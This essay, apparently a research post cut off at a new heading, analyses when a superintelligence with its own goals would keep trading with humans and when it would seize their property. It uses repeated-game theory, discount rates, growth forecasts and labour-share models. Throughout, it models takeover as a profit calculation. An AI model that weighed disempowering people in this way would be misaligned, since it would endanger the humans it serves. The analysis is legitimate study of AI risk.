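# How rapid growth changes a superintelligence's incentive to keep bargains with humans

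## The basic bargain: when keeping a promise pays

An artificial superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every task, including the ones that decide who wins a conflict. Most research on keeping such a system safe is about how to build it so that it shares human goals. A smaller literature, by economists, lawyers and philosophers, assumes that this has failed and that the AI has its own goals and gives little or no weight to human welfare. If it were strong enough, it could take whatever people own. The question is whether it might still leave them their property because it gains more by dealing with them than by robbing them.

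Whether keeping a bargain pays depends on how much the AI could seize today compared with what it would go on getting if it kept its side. Rapid economic growth, which many people expect advanced AI to bring, affects both amounts. It can increase what there is to seize or the value of future trade, and it can shrink humanity's share of the economy. To see what growth changes, we first need to make the comparison for a world without growth.

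### No court above both

Suppose an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, has a simple bargain with humans. The humans keep their property, such as land, companies, power stations and data centres. In every period, the AI gets something from them, such as computing time, materials or labour, and gives something in return. In the main case, a breach means that the AI seizes the humans' property. The humans could not prevent or punish a breach.

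People who trade with strangers can usually go to court if a promise is broken. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose extending this protection to AIs by giving them the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. But they do not think a contract could forbid a takeover. A court can order damages for a vaccine that never arrived, but it can do nothing about an attack that removes the court. As Salib said in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025), "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" A superintelligence would therefore keep the large bargain only if doing so served its own interest.

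### The temptation in a single encounter

Game theorists describe the temptation to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Salib and Goldstein's example is a sale without an enforceable contract. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gains 3. If the buyer takes the goods without paying, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets 0. If the seller takes the money without delivering, the seller gets 5 and the buyer gets 0. If neither keeps the deal, each gets 1.

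If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer gets 1 by not paying and 0 by paying. The buyer does better by not paying in either case. By the same reasoning, the seller doesn't deliver, so both end up with 1.

Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict between humans and AIs has the same structure but larger payoffs. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

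| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs already include weapons, damage and the risk of losing. Peace is worth 6,000 in total and war only 2,000, yet each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein point out that the argument depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values.

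Salib and Goldstein mainly have in mind AIs of roughly human strength, which people could still hope to switch off or defeat. For a superintelligence that nobody could attack, only the right-hand column applies, where it gets 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for leaving people alone. Thompson (2025) analyzes a case like this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI needs zinc, humans own the zinc, and no human government is strong enough to punish theft. If the two sides meet only once, the AI steals the zinc to avoid paying for it.

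Thompson finds that an AI can have a reason to trade rather than steal even in a single encounter, because it cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. If humans produce only enough for their own use, there is little to take, and an AI patient enough to wait for delivery does better by paying in advance for a larger output. This gives some protection to people's future work but none to the land and machines they already have, which the AI would take if it broke the bargain.

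### Repeated play, discounting and the keep condition

When trade can be repeated, someone who cheats a supplier gains once but loses every later delivery. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the general rule for agreements that no outsider enforces. A party breaks the agreement exactly when leaving now is worth more than the present value of everything it can still expect from staying.

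A gain next year, valued as of today, normally counts for less than the same gain now. The relationship may end before then for some unrelated reason, and an AI that already has the resources can invest them and have more next year. Impatience also lowers the weight of later gains. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which future gains lose weight for these reasons. The discount factor, d, expresses the same thing as a weight between 0 and 1. One unit due a period from now counts as d units today, and one unit due in two periods counts as d × d. At a rate of 5% per period, d is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

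Now write P for the prize, which is what the AI gains at once from a breach after subtracting the cost of carrying it out. Write b for the benefit flow, which is what the AI gains in each period from the bargain continuing. If the next benefit is due now and the benefits never stop, a breach would forfeit

b + bd + bd² + bd³ + … = b / (1 − d)

This sum is the continuation value. It is finite, although it has endlessly many terms, because each term is smaller than the one before by the same factor. With d at 0.95, a benefit of 1 in every period for ever is worth 20 today. The AI keeps the bargain if

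P ≤ b / (1 − d)

which is the keep condition. The prize divided by the continuation value is the temptation ratio. Above 1, a breach pays.

The condition also describes a choice between seizing now and seizing one period later, which will matter once things start to grow. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives (1 − d)P ≤ b. The left side is what the AI loses by delaying the seizure for one period, and the right side is what it collects in that period by waiting. So an AI that fully intends to carry out the seizure one day, and is only deciding whether to do it now or next period, faces the same test as an AI choosing between seizure and permanent peace. As long as nothing changes from one period to the next, an AI that meets the condition once will keep postponing the seizure forever.

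Thompson's condition for humans who cannot flee either is a variant of this. Taking everything brings the AI a large amount S once and only a small amount s in each later period, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce. Taking a moderate share brings T in every period. The AI holds back if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S were 100, T were 10 and s were 2, d would have to be at least about 0.92. The bargain that holds here is a poor one for humans, because Thompson's AI never pays for anything. Taking a moderate share keeps production going as well as buying it would, and costs less. Passing the test therefore protects people's output more than their ownership, and how much they keep depends on what else they could withhold.

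Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead of it. That seems too quick, because a long life removes only one reason to discount future gains, the chance that the AI won't survive to receive them. The AI would still have reason to discount them because of the return it could earn on resources it already has.

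### Possible, but not guaranteed

When two sides can each hurt the other, meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 and others against each other. Each player got 30 a round if both cooperated and 17 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 37 and the other player got 0. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, which served as the discount factor.

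A player who cheats gains 7 at once. If the partner then never cooperates again, the cheater loses 13 in every later round. Cooperation can hold if the chance of another round is at least 7/20, or 35%. At 80%, well above that threshold, people who could not talk to the chatbot still cooperated in only 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before play raised that to 84%. The shortfall came from the humans, since the chatbot nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely cheated first.

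Salib and Goldstein's repeated game has the same weakness. Steady trade is a stable outcome, but so is mutual attack, since a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. They therefore emphasize signals and legal rules that help both sides settle on trade. An AI that humans cannot attack doesn't need to fear an attack, so its decision depends much more on whether it expects to gain more from trading or from attacking.

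A superintelligence might not make this calculation. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played much the same way regardless of how likely another round was, while simple learning algorithms responded to the same incentives as people. Those language models are old, and they were hardly planning for the long run. Still, the keep condition describes an agent that weighs the future correctly, and high rates of cooperation in a laboratory do not show that an AI is doing so. A model may cooperate out of habit, which would be reassuring in a small game but much less so if a more capable successor started calculating whether cooperation paid off.

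### Salib and Goldstein's 1,667 trades

Salib and Goldstein extend their model to repeated rounds in which the two sides make small trades under enforceable contracts. If both keep their contracts, each earns 3 and the game moves to another round. In any round, either side can attack instead. Attacking a side that is still trading earns the attacker 5,000 and ends the game.

A gain of 3 per round adds up to 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, which is more than the 5,000 from attacking. From that point on, Salib and Goldstein conclude, each side earns more by trading than it could have earned by attacking. Salib told Filan that you can go to war only once but can trade again the next day. He gave the example of Guatemala, whose natural resources the United States could seize without serious military difficulty. But a seizure would cost something, and Guatemalans are happy to keep selling coffee. The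 argument assumes that humans will keep having something the AI wants to buy, which Salib and Goldstein think could remain true for longer than most people expect.

The count of 1,667 gives a trade in the last round the same weight as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that they ignore discounting, and that including it would generally only mean that cooperation needs more rounds to come out ahead.

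That is true only for an extremely patient AI. With a discount factor of d, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − d). For that total to reach 5,000, 1 − d can be at most 3/5,000, or 0.0006, so d must be at least 0.9994.

| Discount factor per round | Value today of endless trade | Temptation ratio | Rounds until trade overtakes attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 0 | 1,667 |
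| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 0.17 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 0.83 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | 1 | never (equal in the limit) |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 1.7 | never |
| 0.99 | 300 | 17 | never |
| 0.95 | 60 | 83 | never |

The footnote describes the second and third rows well, but in the rows below them, extra rounds do not help. Even a perfectly patient AI with nothing to invest in would breach if each round carried a one-in-a-thousand chance that trade would end for some outside reason, because that chance alone lowers d to 0.999.

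How demanding a threshold of 0.9994 is depends on how long a round lasts, which the model leaves open. If a round is a year, the bargain holds only if the AI discounts the future by no more than about 0.06% a year, far below what ordinary investments earn. If a round is a day, the same threshold allows a discount rate of about 24% a year, and the bargain looks quite robust. But daily trades of 3 come to 1,095 a year, more than a fifth of the prize, so the AI gets far more from humans each year than it does with yearly rounds. Whether the bargain holds depends on how the benefits over a given period, as a fraction of the prize, compare with the discount rate for the same period. With trades worth 300 a round, a discount factor of 0.94 would be enough.

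Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, so the failure at 3 and 5,000 does not refute their case for trade. But it means the case cannot rest only on patience and a long series of small deals if those deals are tiny compared with what the AI could seize.

### Past gains and a known end

The model also favors trade by fixing an attacker's total for the entire game at 5,000, whatever it earned before. An AI that traded for 1,600 rounds and then attacked would finish with 5,000, when one would expect it to keep the 4,800 it had already earned and gain 5,000 more. This rule is hard to justify, because an AI that bought computing time and used it to find prime numbers (Salib and Goldstein's own example of a strange goal) would still have those numbers after an attack. Telser's rule and the keep condition both depend only on future gains and losses, so what the AI has already gained is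 no reason to hold back today.

The difference shows up when trade has a last round. In an appendix, Salib and Goldstein describe a three-round game in which each round of cooperation brings each side 4 and a successful attack brings the attacker a total of 10. Cooperating is better because it brings 12 over three rounds. But if the attacker keeps its earlier gains, an AI that has 8 at the start of the third round will finish with 12 if it cooperates and 18 if it attacks, so it attacks.

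A known last round can also remove the reason to build a reputation in earlier rounds. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter of Rasmusen's game theory textbook, illustrates this with a chain store that faces a new rival in each of twenty markets, one after another. Fighting the last rival cannot scare off anyone else, so the store will not fight. Everybody knows that, so fighting in the nineteenth market would not deter the last rival, and the store will not fight there either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

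Salib and Goldstein accept the point in another footnote, where they say that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed number of rounds. Salib told Filan that if both sides can foresee a near date when trade stops being worthwhile, they should expect to fight then, and so will fight now. A date two million years away might not matter. His argument depends on each side's fear that the other will strike first. If humans could not strike the AI, a known date would probably still undermine trade, because people would stop building and repairing whatever they expected the AI to seize on that date. As trade shrank, the AI would have less reason to wait.

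### Stakes that stand still

In all of these models, the stakes stay fixed while the bargain lasts. Salib and Goldstein write that the wealth from trade could become astronomical, but only because it accumulates over many rounds. In every round, a trade is worth 3 and the prize is 5,000. Thompson likewise gives the AI the same payoff in every period in which it holds back.

This makes the temptation ratio the same on every date, so if the AI has good reason to keep the bargain on the first day, it has equally good reason on every later day. Telser (2009), a book chapter also called *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should break faith when keeping it would harm him and "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". With constant payoffs those reasons never go away, but they might in an economy that doubles every few years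 or every few months. Whether a bargain that was safe on the first day stays safe then depends on whether the trades grow while the prize stays the same, the prize grows faster than the trades, or both grow quickly together.

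## How growth changes the weight of the future: r minus g

Suppose the trades grow while the prize stays where it is. The benefit flow is b today and grows at a rate g each period, so the next benefit is b(1 + g), the one after that is b(1 + g)², and so on. The AI goes on discounting as before, so each benefit also loses weight by the factor d for every period of waiting. The continuation value is now

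b + b(1 + g)d + b(1 + g)²d² + … = b / (1 − d(1 + g))

This is the earlier sum with d(1 + g) in place of d, so growth has the same effect as extra patience. If an AI has a discount factor of 0.95 and its benefits grow by 4% a period, it values the bargain exactly as an AI with a discount factor of 0.988 would if the benefits stayed constant.

The result is easier to use with rates. Since d is 1/(1 + r), the sum comes to b(1 + r)/(r − g). If the first benefit arrives a period from now instead of today, or if the benefits flow in continuously, it simplifies to

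b / (r − g)

Finance textbooks value a share with steadily rising dividends in the same way. The difference r − g is the growth-adjusted discount rate. If r is 5% a year, a flow that never grows is worth 20 times its annual benefit. If the flow grows at 3% a year, it is worth 50 times its initial annual benefit, and at 4%, 100 times.

Salib and Goldstein's example, in which each round of trade is worth 3 and the prize is worth 5,000, shows how sensitive the result can be. At a discount factor of 0.99, trade without growth is worth far less than the prize.

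| Growth of trades per round | Effective discount factor | Value today of endless trade | Temptation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 300 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 0.99495 | 594 | 8.4 |
| 0.9% | 0.99891 | 2,752 | 1.8 |
| 0.95% | 0.999405 | 5,042 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 30,000 | 0.17 |

Nearly all of the change comes in the last tenth of a percentage point. Someone who could not tell growth of 0.9% from growth of 1% could not tell whether the AI would keep the bargain. (The table also holds the prize at 5,000, which is doubtful in an economy where other things are growing.)

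Half of the 30,000 in the last row comes from trades after about the first 6,900 rounds, by which time a single trade would be about 10³⁰ times as large as the first. If the trades grew by 1% a round for only 100 rounds and then levelled off, they would be worth about 596 today. For the total to reach 5,000, growth would have to last about 1,720 rounds, and each trade would by then be about 28 million times its original size. So b/(r − g) is a risky formula to use when r and g are close together, because the result depends on growth continuing for a very long time.

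### When growth catches up with the discount rate

If g equals r, growth and discounting cancel out. Every trade is worth 3 today, however late it comes, and the total passes 5,000 after 1,667 trades. Salib and Goldstein got the same count without discounting, so their model also fits an AI that discounts, provided the trades grow at exactly its discount rate. If g is higher than r, later trades are worth more today than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 and growth of 2% a round, the total passes 5,000 after 293 trades, and the last trade is more than 300 times the size of the first before discounting.

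In both cases the sum has no limit. Taken literally, this means no finite prize could tempt the AI to break the bargain, even if the trades were tiny. It also means the AI could not choose between two bargains of unlimited value. Economists usually treat such a result as a sign that the model has left something out.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, explicitly rule out expected productivity growth that stays above the discount rate forever, which would make a firm's value infinite. In their model, AI firms' productivity occasionally jumps by a factor of about 2.7. They put the chance of a further jump at 50% a year for two years and about 4% a year after that. If the 50% chance lasted forever, expected growth would be about 85% a year, and a firm's value would be finite only if investors demanded an even higher return. With a 4% chance,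 expected growth is about 7%, which an ordinary return on a risky investment can exceed.

Physical limits are another reason growth cannot stay above the discount rate forever. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in less than 120 years. At 3% a year, that would take a little over 1,000 years. This isn't a precise ceiling on the economy, since economic output can grow faster than energy use. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow first. That complaint is fair, and the limits seem to allow a great deal. But if a bargain's value depends on r staying at or below g, it depends on how long the AI expects that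 to last, and the AI's reasons for keeping the bargain may change once growth slows.

### Growth also raises the discount rate

So far r has stayed the same while g changed. This is convenient but usually wrong, because an AI that expects to be much richer in ten years has less use for an extra unit of resources then than it has now. The Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, expresses this as

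r = ρ + ηg

ρ (rho) is pure impatience, the rate at which the AI would discount the future even if its resources never grew. It includes the risk that the AI won't be around to benefit. η (eta) measures how fast extra resources lose value as the AI gets more of them. If the resources it uses grow by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about η%. Doubling the AI's resources cuts the value of one more unit by about 29% if η is 0.5, by half if η is 1, and by three quarters if η is 2.

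In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the rule to work out how advanced AI would affect interest rates. They write it with 1/η, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2, so η would lie between 0.5 and 5. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

If the benefit flow grows at the same rate as the AI's resources, the growth-adjusted discount rate is

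r − g = ρ + (η − 1)g

Growth therefore makes the future weigh more if η is below 1 and less if η is above 1. In the table, ρ is 1% a year, so without growth all of these AIs would value the bargain at 100 years' benefits.

| η | Growth g | Discount rate r | r − g | Value of the bargain, in years' benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5% | −0.5% | no limit |
| 0.5 | 30% | 16% | −14% | no limit |
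| 1 | 3% | 4% | 1% | 100 |
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 3% | 7% | 4% | 25 |
| 2 | 30% | 61% | 31% | about 3 |

If η is 1, faster growth doesn't change the AI's effective horizon. If η is 2, 30% growth shortens the horizon enough that the AI would give up the bargain for a gain worth a little more than three years of its benefits. The horizon is even shorter if trade with humans grows more slowly than the AI's resources.

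The values of η come from studies of people, and nobody knows what η would be for a superintelligence. An AI that wanted as many prime numbers as possible might value its billionth computer almost as much as its first, which would put its η near 0. An AI that wanted to complete one limited task might have little use for anything beyond what the task required, so its η would be high. The second AI would give growing future trade less weight, which weakens its incentive to keep bargains, but it would also have little use for most of what it could seize by breaking them. The rule applies to small amounts of extra resources, and a prize as large as everything humans own could be worth far less to such an AI than its size suggests.

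Chow and colleagues discuss three cases in which growth might not raise r as the rule implies, and each could plausibly apply to an AI. New goods can keep extra resources valuable however rich people become, and an AI might likewise keep discovering new uses for computing power. People may care only about how much they have relative to others, in which case growth that lifts everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. An AI competing with other AIs for control could be in that position. And if growth is uncertain, a cautious agent saves more in case growth turns out to be low. In the standard formula, this lowers the discount rate on a guaranteed benefit by half of η² times the variance of growth. With η at 2 and expected growth of 30%, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower r from 61% to 53%.

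### An AI that reinvests everything

The Ramsey rule describes an agent that uses some of its resources now and saves the rest. An AI that only wanted to own as much as possible at some distant date would invest everything it got, so ρ and η would not affect its decisions.

Suppose an AI's investments return R a year and it cares about how much it will have T years from now. A unit it seizes today would grow to (1 + R)ᵀ units by then. A unit it receives from humans next year would have one year less to grow, so it would become (1 + R)ᵀ⁻¹ units. Next year's unit is therefore worth 1/(1 + R) of today's, whatever the value of T, so the AI's discount rate r equals the return on capital. If that return is very high, the discount rate is too, even for an AI with no impatience at all.

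The AI's wealth grows by R a year plus whatever it earns from trade. As that wealth accumulates, trade income becomes small relative to it, and the AI's growth rate approaches r. The g in r − g is the growth rate of the benefits humans provide, not of the AI's wealth. So r − g would approach zero, making the bargain almost infinitely valuable, only if those benefits kept up with the AI's wealth, which would require the AI to keep buying from humans in proportion to its size.

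In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest growth model, workers and capital produce output, and AI systems can do the work of people. Savings pay for more AI workers as well as more machines, so everything needed for production can multiply. They calculate that an AI that replaces one worker costs about $15,000 to run, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if it saves at least a fifth of its output.

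In a model of this kind, ignoring depreciation, the growth rate equals the share of output saved times the return on investment. If the economy saves 20% of output and grows 30% a year, the return is about 150% a year. An AI that saved everything would discount future benefits at 150% a year, and its wealth would grow at close to that rate, while trades that kept pace with the rest of the economy would grow at 30%. The continuation value of those trades would then be 1/(1.5 − 0.3), or about ten months' benefits.

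The calculation shows that fast growth can go together with a much faster rate of discounting. The gap between them is largest when most people spend what they earn and the AI is one of the few that save. The calculation is not a forecast. The model has no scarce land or energy, and returns would fall if a shortage of either limited investment. If the AI came to own most of the economy, its own saving would also push overall growth up toward 150%.

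### How fast the economy might grow

Growth is still close to its usual range. Real US output rose by 2.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of that to AI investment. That investment has been growing much faster than output. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is about twice that. Wachter and Wachter estimate the productivity gains that would make this spending worthwhile. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total US growth by 2030, and expected long-run growth is about 7% a year.

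Many growth models allow for far faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30% a year and put the odds of AI causing it by the end of this century at about even. They point to the multiplication of AI workers and to a feedback loop in which more output funds more research, which raises productivity and so raises output again. New ideas get harder to find, which weakens the loop, but they calculate that growth would still keep accelerating under fairly modest assumptions. Given the estimated contribution from ideas, each 1% increase in machines and AI workers would have to raise output by a little more than 0.68%. An increase of 0.7% would be enough, and the requirement would be met easily if doubling all machines and AI workers doubled output.

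Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the feedback between different fields of research, such as software and hardware. In a simple simulation, they automate software research completely and other sectors by only 5%. This produces a singularity within six years, which in these models means that output rises toward infinity at a definite date. No real economy could do that, so the simulation is best read as showing how soon growth could accelerate before it hit a limit the model leaves out.

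The main objection is that production has bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. Unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others, so the scarcest task limits total output. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they have taken over, but people improve slowly at the rest, which slows overall growth. When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to US history since 1950, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060.

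The research loop can have its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several, including human researchers, data and computing power for experiments. If AI can help with only part of the research process, adding more AI will achieve less and less. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks exist but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long it will take to automate the last few tasks. A superintelligence better than people at nearly everything would leave few such tasks, so Jones and Tonetti's extreme case seems more relevant to it than their historical one. Energy, materials and construction times could still slow growth.

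Most economists expect much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They expected US growth of 2.5% a year in 2050. Even when asked to imagine rapid progress, with AI by 2030 able to run companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots able to do nearly all industrial work, they gave a median forecast of 3.5% for 2050, with a likely range from 1% to 7%. The economists mentioned the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, and some noted that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. That history is good evidence about technologies that people have to learn to use, but weaker evidence about one that can do the learning and installing itself.

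The growth forecasts differ enough to change some AIs' incentive to keep a bargain. With ρ at 1% and η at 2, the bargain would be worth about 22 years of benefits if growth were 3.5%, but only about three years if growth were 30%. With η at 1, it would be worth the same under either forecast.

### What AI might do to interest rates

An AI that can lend or invest on human markets will want at least the return available there, so interest rates are some evidence about r. Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors come to expect an AI boom. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to persuade them. Real rates would also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, since there is little point in saving for a future they will not live to see. Using inflation-linked bonds and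 forecasts from dozens of countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher.

Markets have so far reacted to AI news in the opposite direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. In a standard model with η = 2, the average fall implies that a release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points.

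Neither reading fits good news about AI progress very well, and there are other explanations. The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy households that save much of them, which would increase demand for safe bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Investors who expected faster growth would then accept a lower yield.

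The natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. AI is a popular explanation, but Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found that their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases. Federal Reserve officials disagree about which way AI will move interest rates. Governor Barr expects it to raise the natural rate by increasing demand for investment, while Chair Warsh expects it to hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

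The yield on safe bonds may be the wrong rate for an AI to use when deciding whether to keep a bargain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Wachter and Wachter find a milder version of the same pattern, in which the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point and the extra return on shares rises by about three.

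In Maresca's economy, if an AI discounted at the bond rate, r would be far below g and the AI would never want to break a bargain that grew with the economy. If it could instead earn the return on shares by investing what it seized, r would be at least nine percentage points above g, and the same bargain would be worth no more than about eleven years' benefits. The second case is more realistic, because a superintelligence would be unlikely to put its wealth into government bonds while data centres and factories were earning 20% a year.

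## Which stakes grow and which do not

In a fast-growing economy, the prize is likely to grow along with the benefits. Suppose the prize grows at a rate k and the benefits at a rate g. If P is today's prize and b is next year's benefit, the temptation ratio t years from now will be

P(r − g)/b × ((1 + k)/(1 + g))ᵗ

If the prize's growth rate, k, equals the benefits' growth rate, g, the last part is always 1. Growth then matters only through r − g, and a bargain that holds today will also hold next year. If the two rates differ, the ratio changes by roughly k − g each year.

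Suppose r is 30%, as it might be if ordinary investments earn that much. A benefit that starts at 1 a year is worth 20 if it grows by 25% a year, but only about 3.6 if it grows by 2%. If the prize is 3 today, the temptation ratio changes over time as follows.

| Growth of prize | Growth of benefits | Ratio today | Ratio in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
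| 0 | 2% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 2% | 0.84 | 6.4 |

In the last row, the ratio passes 1 within a year. (The AI might still hold off for a while, since a prize that grows this fast can be worth waiting for.)

A small benefit can make up much of a bargain's value if it grows fast. If nine tenths of the AI's benefits grew by 2% a year and one tenth by 25%, that tenth would supply nearly 40% of the bargain's value from the start. Fast growth therefore strengthens the AI's incentive to keep a promise if breaking it would mean losing something that grows with the AI's own economy, but weakens that incentive if the AI would lose only what people can do for it.

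### Human labour

Salib and Goldstein think trade in resources alone would not keep the peace for long, because it stops once each resource has gone to whoever values it most. After that, people would need work to sell for trade to continue. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become more efficient than people at every task, but they argue that people could still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they would give up less by doing those jobs than AIs would.

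Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, because piloting repair robots would take computing power away from finding primes.

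The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that much depends on which. People do not need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips gains by hiring people. But people do need energy, and by assumption they get less work out of it than the AI does. An AI short of energy would therefore do better to take over the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

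Even where comparative advantage survives, it implies only some gain from trade, which may be small compared with the prize and may not grow. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. A bottleneck task, such as energy production or logistics, would hold back the rest of the economy if only people did it. So computers end up doing some of every bottleneck task, including those where people have a comparative advantage.

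An hour of human work is then worth the computing power it saves. In Restrepo's model that value levels off, while the economy keeps growing as fast as its stock of computing power. Labour's share of income cannot exceed human brains' share of all computing power, human and machine. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains come to roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, still far more than the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, machines would match human brains in about 16 to 23 years. Ten years later, people would supply about 0.1% of the total.

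Wages also overstate what the AI gains from human work, because the AI has to pay them. Its benefit is the value of the computing power it saves minus the wage. In Restrepo's model, this benefit is zero at the competitive wage, because an owner of computers earns the same return whether or not people work. A single AI that faced no competing employers could pay less and keep the difference. But even if it paid nothing, its benefit could not exceed the value of the computing power saved, which has stopped growing. At a discount rate of 30%, a constant annual benefit has a present value of little more than three years' benefit.

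Restrepo's result depends on AI being able to do all the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which machines can never do one essential physical task. If cognitive and physical work combine in the standard Cobb–Douglas form, in which each keeps a constant share of income, labour's share stays above zero however much computing power there is. Human work would then grow in value as fast as the economy and could support a bargain for a very long time. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that machines can never do the task. A superintelligence would have strong reasons to automate it, and it is hard to name a physical task that a good enough robot could not do.

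Some goods need a human by definition. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives the example of a concert, where part of what the audience wants is human performers. Such goods are a good reason to doubt that labour's share must fall to zero, but a much weaker reason to expect an AI to keep its bargain with humans, because the AI gains nothing when people pay other people to sing. The AI would have to want human singers itself. Salib and Goldstein mention that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for some tasks, but only as a speculative possibility.

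Labour's position could be much stronger before full automation. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that as long as some essential tasks need people, AI eventually makes human work scarce and expensive, so labour keeps a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls to zero and the income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the way to full automation. Fewer tasks need people, but AI makes people more productive at those that remain. Total labour income collapses if the tasks that need people disappear fast enough.

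Labour has historically received most income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put capital's share in developed countries at between 20% and 40%. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital in the United States has not readily substituted for labour. But that capital consisted of machines that needed people to run them, so the finding supports human bargaining power today but is a weak guide to an economy of robots that run themselves.

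Labour's share is already declining in industrialized countries, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which estimates that further automation would lower it again while raising average wages. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share falls whenever the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI can replace workers, is above 1. Over part of that range wages still rise, because output rises faster than labour's share falls. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that the AI still has an incentive to keep the bargain, since people could earn more every year while their work became less and less important relative to what the AI could seize.

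### A ruler's interest in productive subjects

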